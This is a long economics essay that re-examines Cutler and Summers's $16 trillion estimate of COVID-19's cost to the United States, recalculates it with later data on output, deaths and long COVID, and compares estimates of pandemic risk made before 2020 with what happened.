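Cutler and Summers valued every death at $7 million, regardless of age. This matters because about 81% of Americans who had died of COVID-19 by the end of May 2020 were 65 or over (Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, 2020, *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs*).

The case for valuing life-years is that a death at 85 takes away far fewer years than a death at 40. Robinson and colleagues divided a VSL of $10.63 million for a 40-year-old by that person's remaining life expectancy, discounted at 3%, to get about $455,000 per year of life. Multiplying that by the years each victim could have expected gives $9.19 million for someone aged 45 to 54 but only $2.03 million for someone aged 85 or over. The average for COVID-19 victims is $4.47 million. Robinson and colleagues assumed that victims were no less healthy than others their age, and the average would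 be lower if they were.

Supporters of this approach can also cite economic models of lifetime spending. In the models that Hammitt reviewed, the VSL at age 40 is two to more than ten times the VSL in a person's seventies. Summers's earlier work, *Pandemic risk*, used values that varied with age in its main analysis.

One argument for using the same VSL at every age is that a VSL is supposed to reflect what people would pay, and older people don't clearly pay less. They have fewer years left, but also less reason to save. Hammitt cites a review of 26 surveys, in which 14 found a significantly lower VSL among people aged 65 or over, and the other 12 found no significant difference or a higher VSL. Robinson and colleagues say that neither theory nor evidence supports the assumption that a VSL is proportional to remaining life expectancy.

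There is also a moral objection to counting some people's deaths for less. Most American agencies use the same value at every age, partly because the public dislikes the alternative. The Environmental Protection Agency once assumed a VSL 37% lower for people over 65, which became known as the "senior death discount". However, a single value suits risks that affect the whole population. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, which itself uses average values, accepts that a lower one may be right when a risk falls mainly on people with little time left to live.

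The next table shows the total under each method. The last column also applies the method to the impairment term, which uses the VSL too. Survivors of severe disease were younger than the people who died, so valuing life-years lowers the average value for survivors much less than it does for deaths.

| Method | Average value per death | Mortality term (trillions) | Total cost (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
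| Constant, as published | $7 million | $4.4 | $16.1 |
| Constant, agencies' value | $10 million | $6.3 | $19.1 |
| Life-years, from $10.63 million at age 40 | $4.47 million | $2.8 | $14.6 |
| Life-years, from $7 million at age 40 | $2.94 million | $1.8 | $12.7 |

The choice of method therefore changes the total by several trillion dollars, a problem that later work shares. Silva, Goosby and Reid (2023), in *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America*, valued those deaths at $9.8 trillion with a constant VSL and $4.4 trillion with a constant value per life-year.

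Most surveys that found a lower value of a statistical life among older people put the reduction at 20% to 35%. Applying that reduction to victims aged 65 or over would lower the average from $10.63 million to between $7.6 million and $8.9 million. Cutler and Summers's figure of $7 million is defensible but slightly low on this evidence, though they did not use age to justify it.

Using $7 million for a life alongside $100,000 for a year of good health is harder to defend. By the method of Robinson and colleagues, $7 million per life implies about $300,000 per year of life at age 40. At that rate, the estimated mental health loss would be about $4.7 trillion instead of $1.6 trillion. If Cutler and Summers had instead valued the victims' lost years at $100,000 each, the estimated loss from deaths would have fallen to about $0.6 trillion.

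### Possible double counting

People pay to reduce their risk of death partly because they want to keep earning and spending. If the GDP term included output that the dead would have produced, adding it to the value of their lives would count some of the loss twice.

This overlap is small. CBO attributed the fall in output to social distancing, unemployment and lower investment, and did not list deaths among the main causes. Only about 120,000 of the 625,000 forecast deaths would be among people under 65. Even if each of those people would have produced twice the average output per person until 2030, the lost output would be less than $0.2 trillion, or about 1% of the $16 trillion total.

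The estimates for lost output and mental health could overlap more. Cutler and Summers included worry about economic security among the causes of distress, and some of that worry was about the same lost income counted in the GDP term. It is reasonable to count both, because being poorer and being anxious about it are different harms. But research on quality of life may already include some effects of losing work or income, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much.

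Lost income also reduces what people will pay to lower their risks, so a VSL from before the pandemic may be too high. Hammitt argues that the effect is small if the losses are temporary and larger if they persist. CBO forecast that GDP would be below its January projection by about 8% in 2020 but only 1% in 2030, so this is a minor correction.

The sum is therefore a broadly legitimate measure of total harm, but it doesn't separate the harm done by the virus from the cost of avoiding it. Some output was lost to social distancing that kept deaths down. With less distancing, the GDP term might have been smaller and the mortality term larger.

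### What the authors used the figure for

Cutler and Summers wanted Congress to spend more on testing and contact tracing, and they used comparisons to show how large the loss was. They put the total at about 90% of a year's GDP, or nearly $200,000 for a family of four. They also said it was more than twice what the United States had spent on all its wars since September 2001, and about equal to the estimated damage from 50 years of climate change.

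The 90% figure seems to come from dividing the $16 trillion by 2020 GDP in 2012 dollars. In current dollars the share is 79%, and NBER's *The Economic Cost of COVID-19* describes the total as "more than three quarters" of annual GDP. The comparison with wars is also uneven, because the COVID-19 total includes the value of lost lives while the war total includes only government spending.

Cutler and Summers also wrote that the output lost in the Great Recession was only a quarter as large. Their wording suggests they meant a quarter of the output lost to COVID-19. The Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 will cost U.S. $16 trillion, almost a full year’s GDP* (2020) instead described the whole $16 trillion, including deaths and illness, as four times the output lost in that recession.

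The total cost doesn't show how much any particular policy would save, so Cutler and Summers separately estimated the benefit of testing people and isolating those infected. Testing 100,000 people would cost about $6 million, and in some areas 5,000 of them would test positive. They subtracted 20% for people too late in their infection to pass it on and 25% for people who would not quarantine. Isolating the rest would prevent about 2,750 infections, if each person would otherwise have infected one other. (They described this as a 45% reduction in transmission, but 2,750 is 55% of 5,000.) Those infections would have caused about 14 deaths, valued at $96 million, and 33 severe or critical cases, valued at $80 million. The total benefit of $176 million is about 29 times the cost of testing, which they rounded up to "at least 30 times" in their introduction.

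Some of their choices make the estimated return too low. They ignored the further infections that each prevented case would have caused, and they counted no gain in output. But the $6 million covers only testing. They cited the Rockefeller Foundation's estimate that a national programme of 30 million tests a week would cost an additional $75 billion over the next year, and they thought contact tracing might bring the total to about $100 billion. Raising the $6 million by the same proportion reduces the return to about 22 times the cost. The return also depends heavily on how common the virus is. If 1% of people tested positive instead of 5%, the return would be about 6 times the cost of testing.

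The return could hardly stay at 30 times the cost for a programme covering the whole country. On $100 billion, that return would be $3 trillion, while Cutler and Summers valued the COVID-19 deaths and lasting illness they forecast for the following year at about $3.3 trillion. The programme would have had to prevent about nine-tenths of that harm to achieve this return, unless they also counted recovered output. But preventing only about 3% of the harm would have covered the programme's cost. Their recommendation is therefore much more secure than their estimate of the return, and it would still hold with a lower VSL for older people.

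Cutler and Summers proposed that at least 5% of any COVID-19 relief package go to such health measures. They also wanted the United States to keep its testing, tracing and isolation capacity permanently. Their calculation isn't enough to support the second proposal, because they estimated only the cost of a pandemic already under way. A permanent programme also costs money in years without a pandemic, so its value depends on how often pandemics happen.

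## Recalculating the cost with what happened after 2020

Cutler and Summers made their $16 trillion estimate in autumn 2020, before the United States had a vaccine or had gone through its first pandemic winter. Putting later figures into the same four terms gives about $15 trillion. The totals are close only because Cutler and Summers greatly overestimated lost output and greatly underestimated deaths, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

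### Lost output

CBO's 2020 forecasts were in 2012 dollars. The official figures, listed as *Real Gross Domestic Product* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site, are now in 2017 dollars. To make the two comparable, the table multiplies each year's measured output by 0.921. This sets 2019 output equal to the $19,075 billion in CBO's January 2020 figures, so the gaps reflect only what happened afterwards.

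| Year | January 2020 forecast | Measured GDP | Shortfall forecast in July 2020 | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19,495 | 18,678 | 1,527 | 817 |
| 2021 | 19,874 | 19,849 | 1,195 | 25 |
| 2022 | 20,203 | 20,331 | 981 | −128 |
| 2023 | 20,523 | 20,924 | 892 | −401 |
| 2024 | 20,842 | 21,542 | 768 | −700 |
| 2025 | 21,159 | 22,047 | 618 | −888 |

The amounts are in billions of 2012 dollars, and a negative shortfall means output was above the January forecast. In the second quarter of 2020, GDP was 7.3% lower than a year earlier, but by the second quarter of 2021 it was 4.3% above its level two years before. For 2020 as a whole, GDP fell by 2.1%, while CBO's July forecast had implied a fall of nearly 6%.

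Output was below the January forecast only in 2020 and 2021, by a total of $842 billion, about a ninth of the $7.6 trillion that Cutler and Summers counted. Including the surplus of the next four years would turn the loss into a gain of $1.3 trillion, but that gain is hard to attribute to the pandemic. The January forecast may have been too low, for instance because more immigrants arrived than expected.

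Assuming faster growth in the baseline gives a larger loss. From 2014 to 2019, GDP grew by an average of 2.6% a year, faster than CBO expected for the 2020s. If it had kept growing at that rate, output from 2020 to 2025 would have been about $1.8 trillion higher. That is still less than a quarter of the 2020 estimate.

### Deaths

Cutler and Summers forecast 625,000 deaths by autumn 2021, including 450,000 from COVID-19 itself. Reported COVID-19 deaths passed 500,000 in February 2021, with more than half of the forecast year left, and eventually exceeded a million. The forecast was too low for the period it covered, and deaths also continued for longer than Cutler and Summers had assumed.

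Fox Business' *Commission finds COVID pandemic caused $18 trillion in economic damage to US* puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 at 1,476,457. Valued at $7 million each, those deaths come to $10.3 trillion, more than twice the 2020 figure. But the 40% that Cutler and Summers added for deaths outside the official count was reasonable, since excess deaths were less than 50% above the official count of a million or more.

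The count comes from a commission that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, set up to make the case for holding China accountable for the pandemic, so the commission had a motive to prefer a high number. The Heritage Foundation's own summary gives only "over one million" American excess deaths. Using exactly one million would reduce the mortality term to $7 trillion, still well above the original $4.4 trillion.

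### Long COVID

Cutler (2022) called the original $2.6 trillion for lasting illness a guess and replaced it with a new total of $3.7 trillion. By then, studies had found that 12% to 17% of people with COVID-19 still had three or more symptoms 12 weeks after they fell ill. Applying the lower percentage to the 80.5 million confirmed American cases gives at least 9.6 million people, compared with about 1.1 million in the 2020 estimate.

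According to The Hospitalist, Cutler attributed the increase largely to long COVID being more common than he and Summers had guessed. But the new total also includes two costs that the old one left out, $1 trillion in lost wages over five years, as Brookings reports, and $528 billion in medical spending, according to International Business Times' *Researchers are racing to find out what is causing long Covid*. That leaves about $2.2 trillion for reduced quality of life, the only loss counted in 2020, so the estimate for that loss fell. The number of people affected rose about ninefold, while the average loss per person dropped from $2.45 million to about $230,000. The 2020 estimate assumed lifelong damage in survivors of severe or critical disease, and the 2022 estimate covers a much broader group.

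The right figure for the recalculation is $2.2 trillion. Measured GDP already falls when people are too ill to work, so adding their lost wages would count the same loss twice. Medical spending is a real cost, but Cutler and Summers left it out of their total.

The wage estimate is also the least secure part of Cutler's $3.7 trillion. He assumed that long COVID reduced labour force participation by 70% among people with significant impairment, which would put 3.5 million people out of work. NIHCM's *The Economic Burden of long Covid*, a set of slides from an American health care foundation, starts instead from 4.1 million people whose activities are severely limited. If 62% of them would normally work and their hours fall by a quarter, the loss equals about 0.6 million full-time workers, and the slides give a likely range of 0.5 to 2 million. At the wages implied by Cutler's figures, that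 range would mean roughly $0.1 trillion to $0.6 trillion in lost wages over five years.

*Economic Burden of Long COVID*, a newer paper, measured a narrower cost by multiplying the days full-time workers missed through illness or injury by their daily pay. It used a 2022 survey representing about 105 million of these workers. This method relies less on assumptions about how severely people are disabled, but it leaves out the losses of people who had already given up full-time work.

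The quality-of-life figure could be too high, because people who have symptoms after 12 weeks do not necessarily have them for years. It could also be too low, because Cutler counted only confirmed cases up to 2022, and many people caught the virus later or without being tested. He warned that all the inputs were uncertain because the condition was so new.

### A similar total made of different parts

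| Term | 2020 value (trillions) | Later value (trillions) | Source of the later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost GDP | $7.6 | $0.8 | FRED, compared with CBO's January 2020 forecast |
| Premature death | $4.4 | $10.3 | Heritage Foundation commission's excess deaths × $7 million |
| Long-term health impairment | $2.6 | $2.2 | Cutler, quality of life only |
| Mental health impairment | $1.6 | $1.6 | Cutler and Summers, unchanged |
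| **Total** | **$16.1** | **$14.9** | |

The mental health term is unchanged because later rounds of the same two surveys would not fix the mismatch between them. The Heritage commission estimated the mental health loss at $1 trillion.

With the faster-growth baseline for GDP, the total would be $15.8 trillion, almost exactly the original figure, but the original breakdown would still be wrong. Lost output made up nearly half of the 2020 total and makes up about 6% of the new one, while the share from deaths has risen from just over a quarter to more than two-thirds.

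This makes the total depend much more on the value of a statistical life. The total would be $19.4 trillion at the agencies' $10 million per death and $11.2 trillion at the life-years average of $4.47 million. Judging by the later figures, a country with enough money to support its economy can recover its output within about two years and still lose more than a million people. A reader of the 2020 article could instead conclude that a pandemic is mainly an economic disaster that also kills many people.

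### The virus, the restrictions and the borrowing

Most of the recalculated total is harm the virus did to people's health. Some of it has other causes, since excess deaths include indirect ones, and restrictions on daily life added to the distress counted in the mental health term.

The GDP term is harder to divide. USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19's total cost to the economy in US will reach $14 trillion* reports that air travel fell by 57.5% and dining by 26.5% in the first 30 months of the pandemic. Some customers stayed away because governments had restricted travel or closed restaurants, and others because they feared infection, but the effect on GDP is the same in both cases.

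Even if restrictions caused the whole measured shortfall of $0.8 trillion, that would be less than a tenth of the value of the lives lost. Restrictions could have cost more than $0.8 trillion, because they also disrupted schools and medical care, and because government borrowing kept output higher than it would otherwise have been. But they also prevented some deaths, and a net cost would subtract the value of those lives.

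Borrowing explains part of the gap between CBO's July 2020 forecast and the actual recovery. Congress passed two more large relief laws, in December 2020 and March 2021, which the forecast had not assumed. Vaccination also began in December 2020. But neither the new relief nor the vaccines could have had much effect before the end of 2020, and the shortfall that year was already $710 billion smaller than CBO had expected. CBO was therefore too pessimistic about the economy even with the relief it knew about.

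Adding the government's borrowing to the total would be a mistake. Suppose the government borrows $1,000 and gives it to a waiter who has lost his job. The country has lost the meals he would have served, and GDP already reflects that. The $1,000 moves from lenders to the waiter, and later from taxpayers back to lenders. The NIHCM slides also treat disability benefits as transfers rather than net losses.

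Borrowing still has costs. Higher taxes later may discourage work and investment, interest paid to foreign lenders leaves the country, and large relief payments can push up prices. These costs are much smaller than the amount borrowed, but they fall mostly after the years in the GDP table, so the quick recovery of output makes the pandemic look somewhat cheaper than it was.

### Lost schooling

The largest omission from the $16 trillion is probably the harm to children's education. Children who learned less while schools were closed may earn less as adults, and almost none of that loss would show up in GDP by 2025, because most of them had barely started work.

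Economists have estimated the cost of school closures in two ways. In a 2021 report, the World Bank, with UNESCO and UNICEF, converted the closures into lost years of learning. It multiplied those years by the extra pay associated with each year of schooling, added up the result over a working life and discounted it to the present. It estimated the worldwide loss at $17 trillion in lifetime earnings, about 14% of a year's world GDP.

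In a 2020 paper for the OECD, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann assumed that pupils had lost a third of a school year. They used the relationship between adults' test scores and pay to calculate that those pupils would earn about 3% less over their lives. They also used the relationship between countries' test scores and long-run economic growth to calculate that GDP would be 1.5% lower on average for the rest of the century, a loss worth 69% of a year's GDP in a typical country.

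For the United States, these methods give very different estimates. If 50 million pupils were affected and each could expect lifetime earnings worth $1 million today, losing 3% of those earnings would cost $1.5 trillion in total. The growth method puts the loss at 69% of 2020 GDP, or about $14 trillion, which is nearly as much as all of Cutler and Summers's terms combined. Its estimate is so much larger because it assumes that a more skilled workforce makes the whole economy grow faster for decades.

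There are good reasons to doubt such projections, especially the larger ones:

- People with high test scores also tend to have other advantages, such as richer parents, so raising or lowering a child's score may change later pay by less than the correlation suggests.
- Some of the reward for high scores comes from being ahead of others. If a whole generation learns less, employers still have to fill the same jobs from it.
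- Countries with better schools have had them for decades, and their faster growth may tell us little about the effect of one bad year or two.
- The projections assume that pupils never catch up.

The last objection is weaker than many people hoped, since American pupils' average scores in reading and mathematics were still below their 2019 levels in 2024. Test scores also don't measure some of the harm, such as loneliness or pupils who stopped attending. A loss of around $1 trillion for the United States therefore seems plausible, but the $14 trillion estimate depends on a theory of growth that nobody has tested on a shock like this.

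### Why other totals differ

The Heritage commission puts the total cost to the United States at $18.007 trillion. The Patriot Post (2024), a conservative site, quotes the breakdown from Fox Business: more than $8.6 trillion for deaths, $6 trillion for chronic conditions such as long COVID, more than $1.8 trillion in lost income, $1 trillion for mental health and $435 billion for education.

The commission's total is higher than the recalculated $14.9 trillion mainly because it includes $6 trillion for chronic illness, compared with Cutler's full estimate of $3.7 trillion for long COVID. The commission valued each death at about $5.8 million, less than Cutler and Summers did. Its education figure is at the low end for schooling, at less than $9,000 per pupil if 50 million pupils were affected.

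The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research centre, estimated the loss at $14 trillion, counting output alone. Its economic model projected GDP from 2020 to 2023 of $103 trillion with the pandemic and $117 trillion without it, both in 2020 dollars. Both figures are higher than the official data. Measured GDP for those four years was about $91 trillion in 2020 dollars, and CBO's forecast from before the pandemic comes to about the same. The model's path without a pandemic averages $29 trillion a year, although GDP in 2019 was less than $22 trillion. The estimated loss therefore reflects the model's baseline more than the pandemic, and it is another coincidence that $14 trillion is close to the other totals.

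The International Monetary Fund also counted only output, but for the whole world, and it lowered its estimate sharply as economies recovered. In October 2020 it projected a cumulative loss of $28 trillion from 2020 to 2025, relative to its pre-pandemic forecasts. In January 2022 it projected $13.8 trillion through 2024. The second figure covers one year less, which explains only part of the reduction. As with the United States, forecasters expected the damage to output to last much longer than it did.

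### Deaths worldwide

Later data have also changed estimates of the global death toll, though much less than estimates of lost output. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million (range 20.6 to 23.6 million). Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the same period. Annual excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, when total deaths were 17.9% above the expected level, and fell to 3.3 million in 2023.

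| Estimate | Period | Excess deaths (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, published 2022 | 2020–2021 | 14.9 | 13.3–16.6 |
| IHME, published 2022 | 2020–2021 | 18.2 | 17.1–19.6 |
| WHO, published 2026 | 2020–2023 | 22.1 | 20.6–23.6 |

The first row comes from WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). Its range does not overlap with IHME's, although both teams were estimating the same deaths. Each team calculated its range assuming its own model was right, so neither range includes the uncertainty about which model to use.

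The two institutions' estimates have since moved closer together. IHME's later estimate for 2020 and 2021, which Boyd, Baker and Wilson used in their study of islands, is about 16 million. WHO's new percentages for those years imply about 14 million, slightly below its earlier figure. The Heritage Foundation's figure of more than 38 million is far above all of these ranges.

Better models can narrow the gap only so far, because most of the world still lacks the records needed to close it. Countries reported a cause of death to WHO for only about a third of the roughly 61 million people who died in 2023, and a specific cause for only a fifth.

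## Estimates of pandemic losses made before 2020 and what one pandemic can test

Insurers calculate an expected annual loss by multiplying each possible disaster's yearly probability by its loss and adding the results. If a town has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would do $10 million of damage and a 0.5% chance of one that would do $100 million, its expected annual loss is $200,000 + $500,000 = $700,000, although in most years it loses nothing.

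### An expected loss of $500 billion a year

Summers published *Pandemic risk* with Victoria Fan and Dean Jamison two years before he and Cutler estimated the cost of COVID-19. The paper estimates the expected annual loss from influenza pandemics worldwide.

The calculation divides pandemics into two classes. A severe one kills at least 10 of every 10,000 people in the world, and a moderately severe one kills fewer. Fan and colleagues assumed two moderately severe pandemics a century, based on history. The only severe pandemic in their records, which go back to 1700, is the influenza of 1918. One event is too few to estimate a frequency from, so they used published results from a model that AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company, had built for insurers.

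They fitted a fat-tailed curve to those results, in which the probability of a pandemic falls only slowly as its death toll rises. On this curve, a pandemic that kills perhaps 100 million people happens about once in 875 years. On an exponential curve, which has a thinner tail, it would happen once in 27 million years.

| | Moderately severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 2.0% | 1.6% |
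| Average deaths per 10,000 people if one happens | 2.5 | 58 |
| Expected deaths per 10,000 people per year | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Expected deaths per year in the 2015 population | 37,000 | 680,000 |

The two classes together account for about 720,000 expected deaths a year, though Fan and colleagues judged that the true figure could be 40% higher or lower. Most years have no pandemic deaths, but a severe pandemic of average size would kill about 43 million people in a world of 7.35 billion.

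To value the deaths, they assumed that people in low-income countries would give up 0.7% of a year's average income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, and people in high-income countries 1.6%. Multiplying those sums by 10,000 gives the value of a statistical life (VSL) for a 35-year-old. They then adjusted this value for other ages in proportion to remaining life expectancy.

| Country income group | Expected deaths per year | VSL at age 35 | Expected annual loss from deaths |
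|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 125,000 | $55,000 | $7 billion |
| Lower-middle | 390,000 | $230,000 | $100 billion |
| Upper-middle | 180,000 | $1.1 million | $200 billion |
| High | 28,000 | $6.6 million | $180 billion |

High-income countries have 4% of the expected deaths but 37% of the loss in dollars. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should therefore use expected deaths rather than dollar losses as a guide.

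The losses add up to $490 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income, and 95% of that comes from severe pandemics. The often-quoted $500 billion is this sum rounded up, so it leaves out lost output, which Fan and colleagues estimated separately. They took from earlier studies a loss of 1% of a year's world income for a moderately severe pandemic and 4% for a severe one, and converted these into an expected loss of $80 billion a year, though their own probabilities give about $67 billion. Including lost output brings the total to roughly 0.7% of world income.

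Fan and colleagues' estimate covers only influenza, so it leaves out coronavirus pandemics. They did not rule one out, and they reported, from a personal communication, that including most other known pathogens might raise the risk by about half.

### Other estimates and their scenarios

In September 2019, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation*, which put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 4% a year because there had been four in the past century. It estimated deaths and costs in the United States under four scenarios, combining a low or high infection rate with a low or high risk of death. Deaths ranged from 53,674 to 538,094 and the total cost from $413 billion to $3.79 trillion.

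The average cost of the four scenarios is $1.81 trillion. If they are equally likely, a 4% yearly probability of a pandemic makes the expected annual loss about $72 billion. The Council put the cost of seasonal influenza at $361 billion a year, about five times the expected loss from pandemics.

The recalculated cost of COVID-19, about $15 trillion, is four times as high as in the Council's worst scenario. It includes nearly 1.5 million excess deaths, almost three times as many as in that scenario, at $7 million each. The Council used a similar average value per death, about $6.6 million, so the higher death toll accounts for nearly $7 trillion of the $11 trillion gap. Most of the rest is lasting illness and mental distress, which the Council did not price.

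The Council also underestimated the damage to the economy. It put medical bills and work missed through illness at no more than $250 billion, but American output in 2020 and 2021 fell $842 billion short of the pre-pandemic forecast. The Council had left out the cost of healthy people avoiding work and social contact because it knew of few reliable estimates. *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States* (Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda, 1999) had also excluded disruption to commerce and society from its estimate of $71 billion to $167 billion.

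The World Bank did include losses from people's efforts to avoid infection. *Evaluating the Economic Consequences of Avian Influenza* (Burns, van der Mensbrugghe and Timmer, 2006) presented an early version of its analysis. Poultry World's *World Bank calculates economic impact of avian influenza* (2006) reports that the Bank forecast a loss of 3.1% of world GDP in a severe pandemic. The Bank later raised this to 4.8% for a pandemic like that of 1918, and attributed about 60% of the loss to avoidance.

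A 2006 study by Warwick McKibbin and Alexandra Sidorenko for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, covered a wider range. Its mildest scenario had 1.4 million deaths and its worst had 142 million, according to Breaking Travel News' *Bird flu may kill 140 mn, cost $4 trillion*.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk*, also from September 2019, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The WHO and the World Bank had set up the Board the year before. It based the death toll on the 1918 pandemic, which killed as many as 50 million people when the world's population was about a quarter of its present size. At the same death rate, a pandemic today would kill about 200 million people, so the Board's range implies a much lower rate.

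In 2022, the IMF projected that COVID-19 would reduce global output by $13.8 trillion. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) expresses this loss as 14.4% of a year's world GDP in total, or 3.6% a year.

| Source | Scenario | Deaths worldwide | Lost output, % of a year's world GDP or income |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKibbin and Sidorenko | Mildest | 1.4 million | 0.8% |
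| McKibbin and Sidorenko | Worst | 142 million | Over 12% |
| World Bank, later version | Similar to 1918 | Not given here | 4.8% |
| *Pandemic risk* | Average severe pandemic | 43 million | 4% |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | Lethal respiratory pandemic | 50–80 million | Nearly 5% |
| COVID-19 | What happened | 22.1 million | 14.4% |

### What COVID-19 can test

COVID-19 is a fair test of a conditional estimate, meaning a forecast of the loss from a pandemic of a given severity. It killed about 28 of every 10,000 people in the world, which puts it in the severe class of *Pandemic risk* but at only half that class's average death rate. Yet the output loss was more than three times the 4% that *Pandemic risk* assumed. The main reason seems to be that the paper allowed for only one year of losses, since the loss of 3.6% a year is close to its figure. The IMF's projection of the loss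 may also turn out too high, because American output recovered faster than forecasters expected.

Fan and colleagues' forecast of where people would die was less accurate. They expected high-income countries to have about 4% of the deaths in a severe pandemic, or roughly 11 deaths per 10,000 people. The United States alone had about 5% of the world's COVID-19 deaths, or at least 30 per 10,000 people. Fan and colleagues had assumed that a severe pandemic would mostly kill younger adults, as in 1918, but COVID-19 mostly killed old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries.

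One pandemic can also test a ranking of countries, as COVID-19 did with the GHS Index, because there are nearly 200 outcomes to compare. But these outcomes are not independent, because neighbouring countries often had the same waves, as the four central and eastern European countries in Goldschmidt's comparison did. The disease also had the same age pattern everywhere. A virus that mainly killed young adults would have hit different countries hardest, and the ranking might have matched those outcomes better or worse.

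The significance tests in the studies of the GHS Index mostly treat each country as a separate observation. They help show whether an association during COVID-19 could have arisen by chance among those countries, but not whether it would hold for another virus, however many countries are included.

### Why one pandemic says little about probability

Suppose one forecaster had said before 2020 that the chance of a severe pandemic was 1% a year, and another had said 3%. Neither can claim that COVID-19 proved them right. If each year is independent, the probability of exactly one pandemic in 50 years is

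50 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁹,

where p is the yearly probability. Statisticians call the result the likelihood of p, given what happened.

| Yearly probability | Likelihood of one pandemic in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.31 |
| 2% | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.03 |

One pandemic is almost as likely at 1% a year as at 3%. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the second a 52% chance, although the second's expected annual loss is three times as high. One pandemic is stronger evidence against extreme claims. It is more than six times as likely at 1% a year as at 0.1%, so anyone who had thought severe pandemics practically impossible should have changed their mind.

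The result also depends on the period chosen. COVID-19 was the only pandemic in the severe class from 1921 to 2020. The probability of exactly one such pandemic in 100 years is 0.37 if the annual probability is 1% and 0.15 if it is 3%, so this record favours 1% by about 2.5 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take on average between 230 and 325 years of records, depending on which annual probability is right.

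### How forecasters get around the shortage of events

The most obvious solution is to use a longer record. Fan and colleagues went back to 1700, and a 2021 study by Marco Marani and colleagues went back to 1600. This assumes that the distant past is a good guide to the present, but antibiotics have since made plague much less dangerous, and air travel has made it easier for viruses to spread. Old death counts are also unreliable. Even for the 1918 pandemic, estimates range from about 20 million to 100 million deaths.

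Another solution is to learn about large epidemics from small ones, which are much more common. Marani and colleagues listed 476 epidemics, 271 of them with data on deaths and duration. They found that the mix of small and large epidemics had stayed fairly stable for four centuries. They therefore used the whole record to estimate what share of epidemics become very large, and only the most recent 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size occur.

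This method assumes that large epidemics make up the same share of all epidemics as they used to. If modern medicine is better at stopping bacterial outbreaks than new respiratory viruses, that share may have grown, and the method will underestimate large epidemics. Twenty years is also a short period, and seven years with an epidemic out of twenty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 59% a year.

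A third approach is to simulate how pandemics begin and spread. *Global health 2050* describes work by Nita Madhav and colleagues, who estimate the chance that a virus passes from animals to humans and then simulate its spread tens of thousands of times. These models can include changes without historical precedent, such as a warmer climate that brings people and animals into contact in new places. But the modellers have to assume how often viruses cross over, how contagious they will be and how governments will respond, and running more simulations does not improve those assumptions. Fan and colleagues noted that an earlier model by Madhav's group, which used methods similar to AIR's but different assumptions, gave substantially fewer expected deaths.

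### An estimate made since the pandemic

Glennerster and colleagues used Marani's method to estimate the losses from future epidemics of all kinds. They calculate that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 should happen about once every 105 years. Epidemics occurred in 7 of the last 20 years of the data, and each has about a 2.7% chance of being that intense according to their curve, so the yearly probability is 7/20 × 2.7%, or roughly 1%.

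This probably overstates how often a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs. They put its intensity at 0.32 deaths per 1,000 people a year, but their own count of 21.3 million deaths from 2020 to 2022 implies about 0.9. At that intensity, the same curve implies one such pandemic in a little over 200 years.

Glennerster and colleagues estimate an expected annual loss of $712 billion. Deaths account for $519 billion, at a worldwide value of a statistical life of $1.3 million, lost output for $112 billion and lost learning for $81 billion. The total is not directly comparable with the lower estimate in *Pandemic risk*, because Glennerster and colleagues assume that losses will grow with income and convert them into an equivalent constant amount per year. Without that conversion, the expected loss in their base year, 2021, is about $430 billion. This implies about 240,000 deaths a year, a third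 of the 720,000 that Fan and colleagues expected before COVID-19. Glennerster and colleagues attribute their lower estimate partly to using data from a recent 20-year period in which epidemics were historically infrequent.

COVID-19 had only a modest effect on the estimate. Marani's data did not include it, so it did not affect the assumed frequency of pandemics. Counting it as one more epidemic year would raise the rate from 7 in 20 to 8 in 21, or by about 9%.

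COVID-19 did affect the assumed cost. Glennerster and colleagues estimated how lost output rises with the death rate from only five events: the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. Refitting their curve without COVID-19 lowers the output term by about 40%. They assume lost learning is a fixed proportion of lost output, so it falls too, and the total drops by roughly $80 billion. That proportion also comes from COVID-19, and leaving out lost learning altogether would bring the reduction to about $125 billion. Even with COVID-19 included, the curve predicts a loss of only 1.2% of world GDP a year for a pandemic of the intensity they assigned to COVID-19, a third of the actual 3.6%.

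Assumptions that COVID-19 can't test have a larger effect on the estimate. The baseline assumes that no pandemic will be deadlier than the highest credible estimate for 1918. Removing that limit raises the expected annual loss to about $1.5 trillion. Discounting future losses at 2% a year instead of 4% raises it to $2.1 trillion. The estimate had also changed between versions. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) gave it as $800 billion.

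### Warnings and spending

The 2019 warnings were right on the most important point, that a respiratory pandemic could kill many millions of people and that countries were not ready for one. The Monitoring Board overestimated deaths and underestimated economic damage, but a government that had prepared for its scenario would have been much better prepared for COVID-19.

There is little sign that such warnings led to sustained spending. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reviewed recommendations made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, and found that governments and international bodies had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. It described "a cycle of panic and neglect" and said most countries did not consistently devote money and effort to preparedness. Conversable Economist's *Mulling Pandemic Advice from September 2019* (2021) says that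 even committed readers of government reports, including its economist author, skipped the Council of Economic Advisers' report when it appeared.

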